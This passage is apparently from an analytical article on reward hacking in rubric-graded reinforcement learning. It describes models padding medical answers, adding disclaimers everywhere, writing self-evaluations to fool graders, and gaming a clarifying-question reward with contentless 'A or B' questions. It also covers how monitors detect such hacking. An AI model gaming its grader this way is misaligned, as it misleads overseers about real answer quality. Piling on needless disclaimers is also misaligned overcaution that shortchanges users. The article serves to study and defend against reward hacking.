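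The study doesn't report whether the policy restated the rubric's criteria, and its list of grader mistakes has no category for that. The policy never saw the criteria during training, so it couldn't copy them, but it could still learn what they usually required. Mahmoud and colleagues mention an earlier study by He and colleagues (2025) in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric graders.

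Padding did increase, even with the stronger grader. Medical answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The three panel models then compared answers from before and after training. With the criteria in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the criteria, from 1 to 7, were:

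| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

For these ratings, the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it may have widened the gap. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. No people rated the answers in this comparison.

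The criteria probably caused this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as three symptoms or a particular fact, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Each extra item adds words, so such a rubric partly rewards length. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share of criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Some of these disclaimers were surely useful, but a model that learns to add them everywhere will also write more over-cautious answers.

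These are correlations, and the researchers did not test a rubric with more weight on what to leave out. Two other papers propose different repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random part of the criteria at each training step so that the policy can't learn to satisfy one fixed list, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. I doubt that dropout alone would prevent padding, because if nine-tenths of the weight rewards inclusion, a random selection of criteria will usually be about as unbalanced.

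### Can a contentless question earn the reward?

The same approach can reward clarifying questions. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, trained models to ask about images when the answer depends on something the picture doesn't show. In one case, a user who wants two bottles of milk asks whether a hand gesture is appropriate, which depends on the country. AskBench has a judge compare each question with a list of missing details, but this reward adds five simpler scores:

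| Score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Format | +0.5 if the text ends in a question mark and has under 50 words, otherwise −0.5 |
| Relevance | +0.3 if it contains a listed keyword and fits a listed sentence pattern, +0.1 for one of these, −0.1 for neither |
| Novelty | +0.3 if it shares few words with the user's question, down to −0.3 if it nearly repeats it |
| Resolution | +0.5 if the user's reply changes the model's answer, otherwise −0.3 |
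| Reference | 0 to 1 for similarity to an approved question, as scored by GPT-4o |

The novelty score directly guards against echoes, but the relevance score is easier to game. For questions about culture, the keywords include "country", "place" and "rules", and the accepted patterns include any choice of the form "A or B". "Is it one place or another?" contains a keyword and matches a pattern, but the user can't tell from it what the model needs to know. It would still earn 1.1 points from format, relevance and novelty together.

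The contentless question would still score lower than a good one. If the reply doesn't change the model's answer, the contentless question gets 0.8 plus whatever it earns for similarity, while a good question can earn 2.6. But the researchers sampled only two questions per prompt. If neither reply changes the answer, the keywords and format can determine which question training reinforces.

The rule can also undervalue good questions. One of the paper's examples of a location problem is "Is this behavior legal?", where the missing fact is that the user is in Germany. But the keywords for location and orientation include "left", "right" and "toward" but not "country".

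The resolution score has a different weakness in that it rewards a changed answer whether or not the new answer is right. When a user asked whether driving in the left lane was allowed, the trained model asked if the road was one-way or two-way. After being told "two-way", it said no, though it still didn't know the country. If the model would have said yes without asking, its question would have earned the full 0.5.

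Cao and colleagues removed scores from the reward to see what each contributed to a model with 2 billion parameters:

| Reward | Effectiveness of questions |
|---|---|
| All five scores | 0.248 |
| Without resolution | 0.145 |
| Without relevance | 0.126 |
| Without novelty | 0.107 |
| Format and reference only | 0.101 |

Removing the keyword rule halved the effectiveness of the questions, so the rule seems useful despite its loophole. However, the researchers appear to count a question as effective if the reply changed the answer, which the resolution score also rewards. The accuracy of the final answers on ClearVQA, a set of image questions from another team, is better evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model got 16.5% right after imitating approved questions and 34.5% after reinforcement learning. But GPT-4o scored similarity in training, played the user and graded these answers, so the result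 depends heavily on one model.

### What to check during training

A second judge is most useful if it differs from the training judge in both model family and instructions. In the medical experiment, even the strongest judges preferred the padded answers when they were given the criteria, so some comparisons should leave the criteria out. *Rubric Dropout* describes a routine in which, every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts. The developer tracks how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. If that number grows, the developer has reason to stop and read the answers.

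Pairs of clear and ambiguous prompts can show whether a model has learned when to ask for clarification. Cao's team made a clear version of each ambiguous question by adding the missing fact, then trained a separate part of the system to decide whether to ask. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the rate of asking on ambiguous questions from 38% to 83%. The published precision figures imply that the rate on clear questions also rose, from about 19% to 43%, which a test with only ambiguous questions would have missed.

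Developers should also compare samples from different stages of training. They can easily measure each reply's length, the share of the question's words it repeats, and how many disclaimers and clarifying questions it contains. Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" also made "iron" 20 percentage points more common in the forest stories, so signs of a hack can appear in words that aren't rewarded. The bare-question control from the earlier tests is also worth repeating, in case the grader has changed.

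In the experiment with planted features, two monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of six runs. An LLM agent that compared early and late samples found it in all six, and its best version located the start of the hacking to within about 20 steps on average. Each run had only one planted feature, and real training may be harder to interpret if padding, caveats and needless questions all increase together.
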